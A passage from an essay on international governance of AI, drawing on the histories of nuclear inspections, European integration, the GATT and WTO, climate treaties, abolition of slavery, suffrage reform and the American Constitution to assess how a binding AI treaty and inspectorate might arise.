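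Regular reporting gives each government a staff, a budget and records that inspectors can later check. It also creates jobs that depend on the rules. Companies that have paid to comply often want their rivals to pay too, and companies that benefit from the rules may go to court to enforce them.

Scheduled renegotiation gives members regular chances to tighten the rules. The Montreal Protocol requires experts to review the science at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. An AI treaty could let members revise its compute threshold in the same way, without a new round of ratification.

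### What can keep it weak

A weak institution can satisfy the demand for action without solving the problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the example of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution continued to rise. A minister under pressure to act on AI could likewise point to the Delhi declaration or the Paris Call as evidence of action.

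Unanimity rules, such as the one for amending the Council of Europe's AI convention, also keep institutions weak. But they help attract members at the start, so founders may have to choose between a body that is easy to join and one that is easy to strengthen.

### Nuclear inspections, 1953 to 1997

The IAEA is the best example of a weak inspectorate that became much stronger. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes most of the steps.

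| Date | Step | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | States found the IAEA | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 |
| 1961 | Rules for inspecting small reactors | Growing exports of reactors and fuel |
| 1965–68 | Rules for larger reactors and fuel plants | Soviet support from 1963, and a growing industry |
| 1971 | Model agreement covering all peaceful nuclear material in a state | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
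| 1992–95 | Wider use of existing powers, such as unannounced inspections | Discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol, giving access beyond declared nuclear sites | Iraq, and North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 |

The IAEA's first inspection rules were very weak. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that a state could reject any inspector, got at least a week's notice of each routine visit and chose the inspector's route through the country. The Soviet Union and India opposed even this system, and the Soviet Union changed its position only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Belfield reports the objection that the main states agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI today. Fischer's account suggests that their agreement in 1957 did not extend to inspections.

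Inspection powers also grew unevenly. The 1971 model agreement extended inspections to far more material but restricted inspectors to agreed points within each plant and reduced the number of visits. Not every warning led to reform. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, former inspectors publicly questioned whether the IAEA would have detected misuse in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). The big reforms came only after the Gulf War ten years later, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. Carlson and colleagues explain that the IAEA had no procedures for finding a secret programme with no obvious links to declared sites. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

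Some of the IAEA's later strength came from a clause that lets a state invite inspections of its own plants. The United States got Thailand to propose it at the founding conference in 1956. Fischer and most of his colleagues thought the proposal naive because they could not imagine a state wanting inspections. The IAEA now uses the clause to inspect members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The founders of an AI body could include a similar clause even if they expected no state to use it soon.

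The Additional Protocol was a new agreement that each state could accept or refuse. According to the IAEA, its board had approved 46 such protocols by December 1999. By 2020, 136 were in force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states accepted theirs because other countries made it a condition of nuclear cooperation. Inspections expanded by consent, but that took decades and required a war and some commercial pressure.

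### From coal and steel to the European Union

European integration is a weaker example of voluntary promises becoming binding rules than it looks, because it began with a strong institution. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a joint authority. German industry was recovering, and France wanted to restrain it before it could support another war. Six countries signed a treaty in April 1951, and the High Authority started work in August 1952. It could tax coal and steel companies, inspect their records and fine them, which gave it powers at levels 3 and 4 from the start, but over only two industries.

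The Community then grew mainly by covering more subjects and admitting more members. The next attempt, a joint European army, was too ambitious, and the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954. Governments returned to economics and signed the treaty for a common market in 1957, a few months after the Suez crisis showed France and Britain how little they could do without American support. In 1963 the Community's court ruled that a Dutch importer, Van Gend en Loos, could rely on that treaty in a national court. Companies with something to gain could then help enforce the rules.

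A dispute over majority voting halted this progress. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from meetings for about six months. The compromise that ended the dispute gave each government, in practice, a veto over important matters. The veto lasted until the Single European Act, which governments signed in 1986 because they feared falling behind the United States and Japan. The Act allowed majority votes on most laws for the single market. German reunification in 1990 helped produce the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set out plans for a common currency and let the court fine governments that ignored its judgments.

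The example of the European Coal and Steel Community suggests starting AI governance with real powers over something narrow, such as the largest data centres. But the Community's six founders were democracies under American military protection. The United States and China are military rivals, so they would find it much harder to accept a body like its High Authority.

### From GATT to the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as a temporary arrangement. Twenty-three countries signed it in 1947 while they waited for a stronger trade organisation, which failed because the US Congress would not approve it. GATT panels judged disputes, but their reports took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block them.

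GATT grew through repeated rounds of negotiation. By the eighth round, which opened in 1986, exporters depended on the system and wanted it to cover more of their trade. Other countries also wanted protection from the United States, which had lost patience with the panels. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT, according to Downs and colleagues. The round created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in January 1995 and reversed the voting rule, so that a panel's report now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

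The United States and the European Community avoided the need for unanimity by leaving the old agreement and joining the new one. Other countries would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets if they had stayed in the old agreement, so they consented under pressure.

The new system later broke down because it still needed consensus to appoint judges. The United States thought the WTO's appeals body had exceeded its powers, so it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. A losing country can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that does not function. The EU, China and some others agreed on a substitute for disputes among themselves.

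### Fifty years without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. None of the convention's 189 members has withdrawn, perhaps because a state can cheat without leaving.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to strengthen it. In 1986 they agreed to send each other yearly declarations about their laboratories, but in most years fewer than half did so. After the Gulf War they asked experts to study verification, and in 1995 they began negotiating an inspection protocol. The chairman had a full draft ready by spring 2001. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research.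 The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

Nuclear inspections may have succeeded because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, whereas a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with ordinary equipment. AI shares some features with both. Training a frontier model requires a data centre that is hard to hide, but someone who steals the finished model can carry it away on a disk.

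### From Kyoto to Paris

Climate negotiators began with a framework convention in 1992 and added binding targets for industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and left before the penalty could apply. Japan and Russia refused to take on new targets. Countries were so slow to ratify an amendment setting targets up to the end of 2020 that it entered into force only on the last day of that year.

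The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country by letting each set its own target. Members must submit a new target every five years, but the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Finke notes that by September 2025, only 57 of 194 members had submitted the plans due that February. Whether Paris was a retreat from Kyoto's binding targets depends on the alternative. Those targets never covered China's emissions, and the United States abandoned Kyoto, so a stricter successor might have covered very little of the world's emissions.

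### Does good compliance prove that a treaty works?

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, some by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. But the targets required little or nothing of Russia and other former communist countries, whose emissions had already collapsed along with their heavy industry.

Downs and colleagues made a general objection of this kind in 1996. They argued that states mostly choose to sign treaties they can easily obey. The finding that states usually obey treaties without any threat of punishment therefore doesn't show that enforcement matters little, as some scholars had concluded. Downs and colleagues thought the important thing was a treaty's depth, which they defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

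In one model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more by cheating while the other complies. This temptation grows with the size of the cut. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Treaties that demand more therefore need stronger enforcement, and both the WTO and the EU strengthened enforcement as their rules became more demanding.

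Perfect compliance with the White House Accord would prove little, because each company sets its own standards. This objection is weaker against some arms treaties. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range missiles, and they gave no outside body the power to punish violations. Downs and colleagues discount this example because the Soviet system later collapsed, but the collapse came four years after the signing.

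Another reply is that even an easy treaty may change what states do later. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) reviewed work suggesting that international law and institutions matter. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to restrict them afterwards. Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these countries had mostly changed their policies before accepting the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. The effect is probably real, but keeping payments open is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI.

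Zaelke and Higdon (2021) argue in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* that compliance improves most when incentives and norms work together. It also depends heavily on the choice of rule, as the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships shows. Downs and colleagues report that earlier limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. Rules requiring separate ballast tanks then achieved almost perfect compliance, because inspectors could check a ship in port and detain it, costing the owner about $20,000 a day. A rule about registered chips would probably be easier to enforce than one about how companies use them.

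### Exit clauses

Governments accept strict rules more readily when they know they can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, which reassured countries that were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, but they can withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests, and each member decides for itself whether that has happened. North Korea used the clause in 2003. The United States used a similar one, with six months' notice, to leave its missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002.

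Finke proposes that an agreement limiting AI training should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions that must be met before members can safely relax the limits. These would address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave earlier by giving four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

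A five-year limit is much easier to accept than a permanent one, but it favours members that want the agreement to fail. They could block agreement on the conditions and then refuse an extension. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to expand. The notice period has a similar weakness, because a cap on training does not stop anyone from building data centres. A member could finish a large one first and then give notice.

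The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how expiry dates can undermine an agreement. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* lists expiry dates from 2020 to 2041, including January 2031 for the cap on uranium enrichment. US Republicans attacked these dates because they wanted Iran to dismantle its programme permanently. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, later said he had wanted a shorter term, according to Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025).

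The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, long before the main limits were due to expire. President Trump needed no vote in Congress to leave, as with the Paris climate agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes what followed. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions only until 18 October that year, and they used that power in August. The deadline gave them a reason to act rather than keep negotiating.

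Inspections have barely recovered. In June 2026 the IAEA's chief said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran requires access for inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the UN's sanctions committee was paralysed (Kossaify (2026), *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). By November inspectors had visited only one undamaged power plant in the latest quarter, and Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). If an AI agreement ended this way, each side could be left unsure what the other had built.

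### How long inspections take to arrive

The table shows the time from a serious proposal to the start of inspections, or to the start of the nearest equivalent if there were no inspections. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Proposal | Working system | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IAEA inspections | 1953 | 1962 | About 8 |
| Inspections of all peaceful nuclear material in a state | 1958 | 1972 | About 13 |
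| Additional Protocol | 1992 | 1997 | About 6 |
| Coal and Steel Community | 1950 | 1952 | About 2 |
| WTO's binding rulings | 1986 | 1995 | About 8 |
| Biological weapons inspections | 1991 | None | 35 so far |
| Reviews of emissions under Kyoto | 1995 | 2007 | About 12 |
| Common progress reports under Paris | 2011 | 2024 | About 13 |
| Iran deal | 2013 | 2016 | About 2 |

AI develops much faster than this. Finke's figures of four months to build a frontier data centre and seven months for the American lead are both shorter than any wait in the table. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI systems, measured tasks by how long they take skilled people. They found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster rate from 2024. Even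 at the slower rate, that length would grow about elevenfold in two years and more than ten-thousandfold in eight. Rules negotiated with today's models in mind could be finished after those models had gone out of use.

The two fastest cases had unusual advantages. The Coal and Steel Community had only six members, and the Iran deal could use inspectors who already worked for the IAEA. Treaties that follow an accident can also move quickly.

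Technology need not be the main cause of delay in making AI rules binding. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that at least some verification methods could be ready in one to two years. They warn, however, that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder. They also think good verification could encourage governments to negotiate. Governments could therefore train inspectors, register chips and test verification methods before they agree on any limits. Iran and the other parties settled the terms of their nuclear deal in July 2015, and it took effect six months later.

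## Learning from changes that powerful interests opposed

The IAEA and the WTO grew stronger largely because powerful members wanted them to. An authority that restricted frontier AI would have to overcome resistance from some powerful governments and companies, so its supporters sometimes cite larger changes that happened even though powerful people opposed them. Common examples are the end of slavery, the extension of the vote and the replacement of the first American constitution. Because these attempts all succeeded, they don't indicate how often such attempts fail, but they can show why opponents gave way and how far they did so voluntarily.

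### Why Britain gave up the slave trade

In 1805 Britain dominated both the slave trade and the sugar business that depended on it. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported since 1791, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the West Indian colonies. Until 1867, Britain also kept pressing other countries to end the trade.

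Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in suppressing the slave trade, many of them sailors who died of disease off West Africa, and 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols together cost only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britons gave up, including the slave trade itself (0.55 per cent) and exports to the West Indies (0.54 per cent). These figures are rough because they depend on how much trade Britain would otherwise have done. The listed items also add up to 1.95 per cent, not the 1.78 per cent that Kaufmann and Pape print. A limit on frontier AI would probably also cost far more in forgone products than in inspections.

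Some historians doubt that Britain gave up much. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that slavery had become an obstacle to British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this as discredited, because sugar output reached a record in 1805 and Britain's share was still rising. In the 35 years after the 1807 ban, British West Indian output fell by nearly a quarter while output in rival slave economies more than tripled. This is good evidence against Williams's argument for 1807 but weaker for 1833, because by then the planters' business had shrunk, though partly as a result of the earlier ban.

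*Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) groups the usual explanations for abolition under ideas, economics and the resistance of the enslaved. *Gunboat Abolitionism* (Blackburn) adds national rivalry. By 1807 Parliament knew that the US Congress would probably end slave imports the following year, and it did not want the Americans to take the moral credit.

Kaufmann and Pape explain abolition through domestic politics. The core of the movement was the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from universities and many public offices. They accepted great sacrifices for strangers because they saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, and feared that God would punish England for it. They were never a majority, and in the years before 1807 only about thirty members of the House of Commons were committed abolitionists. But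 the slave interest could rely on only about twenty to thirty-six members, and most of the House had no firm commitment. Ending the slave trade was a popular concession that, unlike reforming Parliament, left the ruling conservatives' power at home intact.

After 1832 the Dissenters had more direct power, because they made up about 21 per cent of voters and the two main parties were usually 4 to 16 percentage points apart. In 1841 a government that wanted to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms fell after 33 of its own side deserted it. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a mainstream party accepts a moral faction's expensive programme because it needs the faction's legitimacy or votes. They acknowledge that this case cannot test their theory, because they built the theory from it alone.

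A newer paper by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan examines the votes in Parliament on ending the naval patrols. It finds that members who supported the patrols did so mainly for ideological reasons, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The two accounts are compatible, since a member could vote on principle and still owe his seat to Dissenters.

The commitment had limits. For eleven years British consumers paid about £5 million a year extra for sugar that slaves had not grown. In 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on slave-grown and free-grown sugar. Demand for slaves then rose in Brazil and Cuba, and West Africa was soon exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record.

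An AI equivalent of the Dissenters would be a bloc of American voters who cared about AI above everything else and whose votes both parties needed. Polls showing that most people want AI to slow down do not show that such a bloc exists. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, stresses how many people were horrified by the slave trade and did nothing about it. The abolitionists organised that feeling, and in 1833 they sent Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

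### What the payments bought

Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million, about 5 per cent of GDP at the time. The government borrowed the money and, according to Marginal Revolution, finished repaying it only in 2015. The former slaves got nothing and had to go on working for their owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. But the planters may not have had the power to insist on it, since by 1833 they could count on fewer than twenty members of the Commons. Kaufmann and Pape think the compensation passed mainly because upper-class legislators did not want to set a precedent for taking property. If so, the money did more to reassure owners of other kinds of property than to buy off the planters. Compensating companies for chips left idle by a training cap might likewise matter most to legislators who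 worry about which industry would be next.

Britain also paid foreign governments. In 1815 it gave Portugal £300,000 for slave ships that the British navy had illegally seized, and cancelled the remaining three-quarters of a £600,000 loan, according to Leslie Bethell's *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*. In return, Portugal outlawed its slave trade north of the equator, but the trade to Brazil could continue from further south.

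Spain received £400,000 under an 1817 treaty with Britain and promised to end its slave trade completely by 30 May 1820 (UK Parliament, *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*). The treaty also set up an early form of inspection. Warships of either navy could search suspected slavers flying either flag, and courts with equal numbers of British and Spanish members would judge the captured ships without appeal. Portugal accepted a similar system that year, in a convention that Britain later reproduced in the *Slave Trade Act 1824*. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the resulting network of treaties as one of the first international treaty regimes, and says it was backed by military force.

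Under the inspection rules, a warship could detain a vessel only if slaves were on board, so a slave ship waiting empty off the African coast could not be detained. Slave ships could also change flags, often to that of the United States, which refused searches until 1862. Spain accepted stricter terms in 1835, but its colony Cuba went on importing slaves until 1867, 47 years after the treaty's date for ending the trade.

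Britain paid Spain for a promise before it could see whether Spain would keep it. A fund for AI restraint would do better to pay in instalments, after inspectors had confirmed each step. Even then, a company could move a training run to a country that had refused inspections, much as a ship could change flags.

### Gunboats and revolts

Brazil's case shows that a country can sign an agreement without carrying it out. When Brazil became independent, the British foreign secretary, George Canning, saw that its need for recognition put it "at our mercy" on the slave trade. Brazil signed an abolition treaty in 1826 in exchange for recognition and passed its own ban in 1831. Yet it imported at least three-quarters of a million slaves during the 1830s and 1840s, according to Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*.

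In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) notes that Lord Aberdeen, then foreign secretary, wanted at least a façade of legality. His excuse for using force was the 1826 treaty, in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian ports and burned slave ships. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade that September and, this time, enforced it. Slavery itself remained legal there until 1888.

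The patrols at sea captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but Gwee and Tan find that they reduced the slave trade only modestly and that Brazil's law reduced it much more.

Britain was far more careful with strong countries. It stopped searching French ships in 1845 after an outcry in France, and France freed its colonial slaves by its own decision during the revolution of 1848. In 1858 Britain began seizing slavers in Cuban waters but withdrew when the United States objected. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, which examines the lessons people draw from the campaign, recommends using force sparingly. For AI, the more basic difficulty is that no country has the power over the United States or China that Britain had over Brazil. Those two could treat smaller countries as Britain treated Brazil, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow it.

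Enslaved people also forced change themselves. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery and founded Haiti in 1804. Their owners never consented, though in 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti promise 150 million francs in compensation. In Britain the revolt at first set abolition back, because it frightened Parliament away from any reform. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped abolition, because planters' militias responded by killing hundreds of black people and burning Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. Thomas Buxton, the leading abolitionist in the Commons, warned of civil war in the colonies, so even the peaceful vote for abolition in 1833 took place under some threat.

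In *The Abolition of Slavery and the End of International War* (1989), the political scientist James Lee Ray suggested that the moral progress that ended slavery might also end war. Britain's campaign against the slave trade supports this only weakly, because moral conviction changed British policy, but much of the rest of the Atlantic trade ended because of the Royal Navy. A similar campaign against war, or against dangerous AI, would need a state that was both morally convinced and strong enough to press other states.

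### Why elites shared the vote

Britain extended the vote in stages. The first reform, in 1832, raised the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million people. Further acts in 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote, but women did not get it on the same terms as men until 1928. The existing elite had good reason to resist, since poorer voters could vote to tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Elites could not keep their power by simply giving the poor money, because the poor had no reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed.

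Suppose a poor family gets 10 a year under elite rule, or 15 in a year when the elite hands over as much as it can. A revolution would destroy some wealth but give the family 13 every year from then on. If the family values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, a revolution is worth 130 to it and the vote is worth 150, because voters would choose the full transfer every year.

A promise from the elite is worth less, because the elite will pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If revolution is possible in one year out of five, the promise is worth 114 and the family revolts unless it gets the vote. If it is possible in three years out of five, the promise is worth 132 and the elite can keep its power by paying.

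An occasional threat is therefore more likely than a constant one to produce a lasting institution. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the best-organised workers' movement in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy.

Their historical evidence is mainly about timing. Riots preceded the British acts, and Sweden's decisive reform came in December 1918, after revolution in Germany and large protests at home. They reject changing ideas as the main cause because Enlightenment writings had circulated for decades before most of the reforms. They also reject party advantage, because the Conservatives passed the 1867 act and lost the next election. That act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the countryside, where Conservative support was strongest.

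*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), by Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, offers an explanation that does not depend on revolution. When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving favours to just over half of them. As the electorate grows, each voter's share of the favours becomes too small to win votes, so parties compete by offering things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Members of the elite who got few favours, or who lived in filthy, growing towns, could therefore gain from a wider vote. As evidence, Lizzeri and Persico cite British towns' rising spending on public health after the reforms. If they are right, part of an elite may give up exclusive power because it would benefit from doing so.

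In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested statistically whether the threat of revolution increased support for reform. They counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. In these riots, which took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. This is good evidence that fear changed how existing voters voted.

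A later paper by Aidt and Franck, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), studies how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the first reform bill survived by a single vote. Peaceful agitation and public support mattered a good deal, and some members expected their areas to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but the rural riots had none that Aidt and Franck could detect. Fear of revolution was probably only one of several causes of reform in 1832, all of which were needed because the vote was so close.

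In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply the historical argument to AI. They argue that British workers shared in the gains of industrialisation only after they had won political power and formed unions, and that people will need similar counterweights to steer AI. This is plausible within a democracy, but it does not transfer easily to a global authority, because the world has no common electorate and people in poor countries cannot overthrow the American or Chinese government.

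The argument about promises applies better to AI. In 2025, China used its controls on rare earths to win a one-year truce, which is the kind of temporary concession that ends when the threat does. The Netherlands' near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines may not last. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, a country in that position should use its leverage to demand a lasting say in an institution rather than a favour that the stronger side can withdraw. But institutions can be less permanent than the model assumes. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and took the vote from 2.8 million men two years later.

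### Why incumbents block change

If a reform benefits a country as a whole, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why this often fails. They distinguish people who would lose income from people who would lose power. Those who would lose income can accept a payment, and if they have no political power they cannot block the reform anyway. Rulers who fear losing power are harder to compensate, because once they have lost it they cannot make anyone keep paying them.

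*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) develops the idea with examples from the nineteenth century. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry and railways because they feared the social changes these would bring. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that rulers block change most when they are strong but insecure. Rulers who face constant competition risk being replaced if they fall behind, and completely secure rulers have nothing to fear from change. A foreign threat also reduces blocking, as when Russia built railways much faster after losing the Crimean War.

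The West Indian planters mostly stood to lose income, so £20 million could settle the matter. Nvidia would be in a similar position if a treaty reduced its chip sales. The American and Chinese governments, however, would give up power, and a promise to compensate them later would depend on the goodwill of rivals. A seven-month lead might also make a government feel strong but insecure, though the model concerns rulers who fear losing office, and a government may be secure at home while its country's lead shrinks. Foreign threat pushed Russia to accept new technology, but with AI it may hinder change, because it gives governments a reason to refuse limits.

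### The American states' second attempt

The American case is the closest to a treaty, because the members were states that had just become independent. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, joined the thirteen states in a "perpetual" union. Congress could not tax, so it asked the states for money. According to Keith Dougherty's *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2001), they paid only about 40 per cent of what it requested. The states had the same free-rider problem as the members of the ten-state treaty, since each benefited from a common army and credit whether or not it paid.

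Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island blocked a 5 per cent import duty in 1782 that would have given Congress its own income, and New York blocked a second attempt in 1786. New York had much to lose because it collected a great deal of money from duties at its own port, some of it at the expense of neighbouring states.

The 1787 Philadelphia convention got around this rule. Its new constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it, and would bind only those that did. The decision went to specially elected conventions, bypassing the state legislatures, which would lose power. James Madison defended the change in *The Federalist* by arguing from treaty law that one party's breach of an agreement frees the others, and every state had breached the Articles by not paying.

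The vote was close in several large states. Massachusetts ratified by 187 to 168 after supporters agreed to recommend amendments, which eventually became the Bill of Rights. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Virginia followed by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27, partly because both now risked being left out of the new union.

Rhode Island sent no delegates to the Philadelphia convention, and its voters rejected the constitution by about eleven to one in a referendum that supporters boycotted. By 1790 it was the only state outside the union. On 18 May the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade with it and demand payment of its share of the war debt, and the town of Providence was threatening to leave the state. Eleven days later a Rhode Island convention ratified by 34 to 32, before the House of Representatives had acted on the bill. Like the countries that had to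 choose between the old GATT and the WTO, Rhode Island gave legally valid consent, but it could no longer keep the earlier arrangement.

### Does a union need an outside enemy?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that politicians form federations in response to a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for expansion, and he thought this was true of every federation he examined. In 1787, for example, Britain still held forts on American territory and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships, and the early *Federalist* essays discuss foreign danger at length.

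A threat of this kind existed throughout the 1780s, so it does not explain why the states accepted a strong union in 1788 when they had accepted only a weak one during the war. An uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786 probably helped, as did creditors who wanted a government able to pay its debts. Riker's condition is also easy to satisfy, because almost every state has some foreign enemy. Alfred Stepan objected in 1999 that countries such as India, Belgium and Spain adopted federal arrangements mainly to hold a diverse country together.

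If Riker is even partly right, a world authority would be hard to form, because the world as a whole has no outside enemy. President Reagan told the UN in 1987 that its members' differences would quickly vanish if they faced a threat from another planet. AI that escaped human control could have the same effect, but only if both leading governments believed in the danger and feared it more than they feared each other. Otherwise, a foreign threat is more likely to unite the United States and its allies against China, which would produce two strong blocs rather than a global authority.

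People have used the American founding as a model for world government since at least the 1940s. Carl Van Doren called his 1948 history of the Constitutional Convention *The Great Rehearsal*, with the United Nations in mind. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr replied to such hopes in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), arguing that a constitution cannot create a community, and that the Americans were making "a more perfect union" out of one they had already formed by fighting a war together.

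The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, proposes that a few states begin a treaty-making process for AI like the one that started at Annapolis in 1786, where delegates from only five American states met and called for the Philadelphia convention. The one feature of this procedure worth copying is a threshold below unanimity, which stops a single reluctant state from blocking everyone.

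But the procedure worked for the Americans partly because Rhode Island, which was reluctant, had less than 2 per cent of the population and could not manage without its neighbours' trade. Virginia, the most populous state, had called the Annapolis meeting and supplied much of the plan. In AI, the reluctant parties include the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

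### Which mechanisms have a counterpart today

| Mechanism | Slavery | The vote | US Constitution | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided elites | Most legislators had no firm stake in slavery | Reformers and conservatives in Parliament | Virginia's leaders against New York's governor | AI companies disagree about slowing down |
| Threat | Slave revolts, fear of divine punishment | Riots and fear of revolution | Foreign powers, unrest at home | Losing control of AI, or losing to a rival |
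| Payment or concession | £20 million to owners, money for Portugal and Spain | Welfare could delay the vote | A promised bill of rights | Chips, access to models, compensation |
| Coercion by the strong | British navy against Brazil | None from abroad | A threatened trade ban on Rhode Island | Possible against small states only |

Elites were divided in all three cases, and this is the clearest parallel with AI. Anthropic and Nvidia publicly disagree about slowing AI development, much as manufacturers and planters had different interests in slavery. But this disagreement has not yet affected the American government's position on global governance, and outsiders can see little of any division within the Chinese leadership.

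The danger from AI also gives governments a reason to act, but a weaker one than rioting gave Parliament in 1831. Members of Parliament could see burning hayricks and knew that reform might calm the people responsible. With AI, one government's restraint reduces the danger only if its rival also holds back, and fear of the rival is a reason to continue development.

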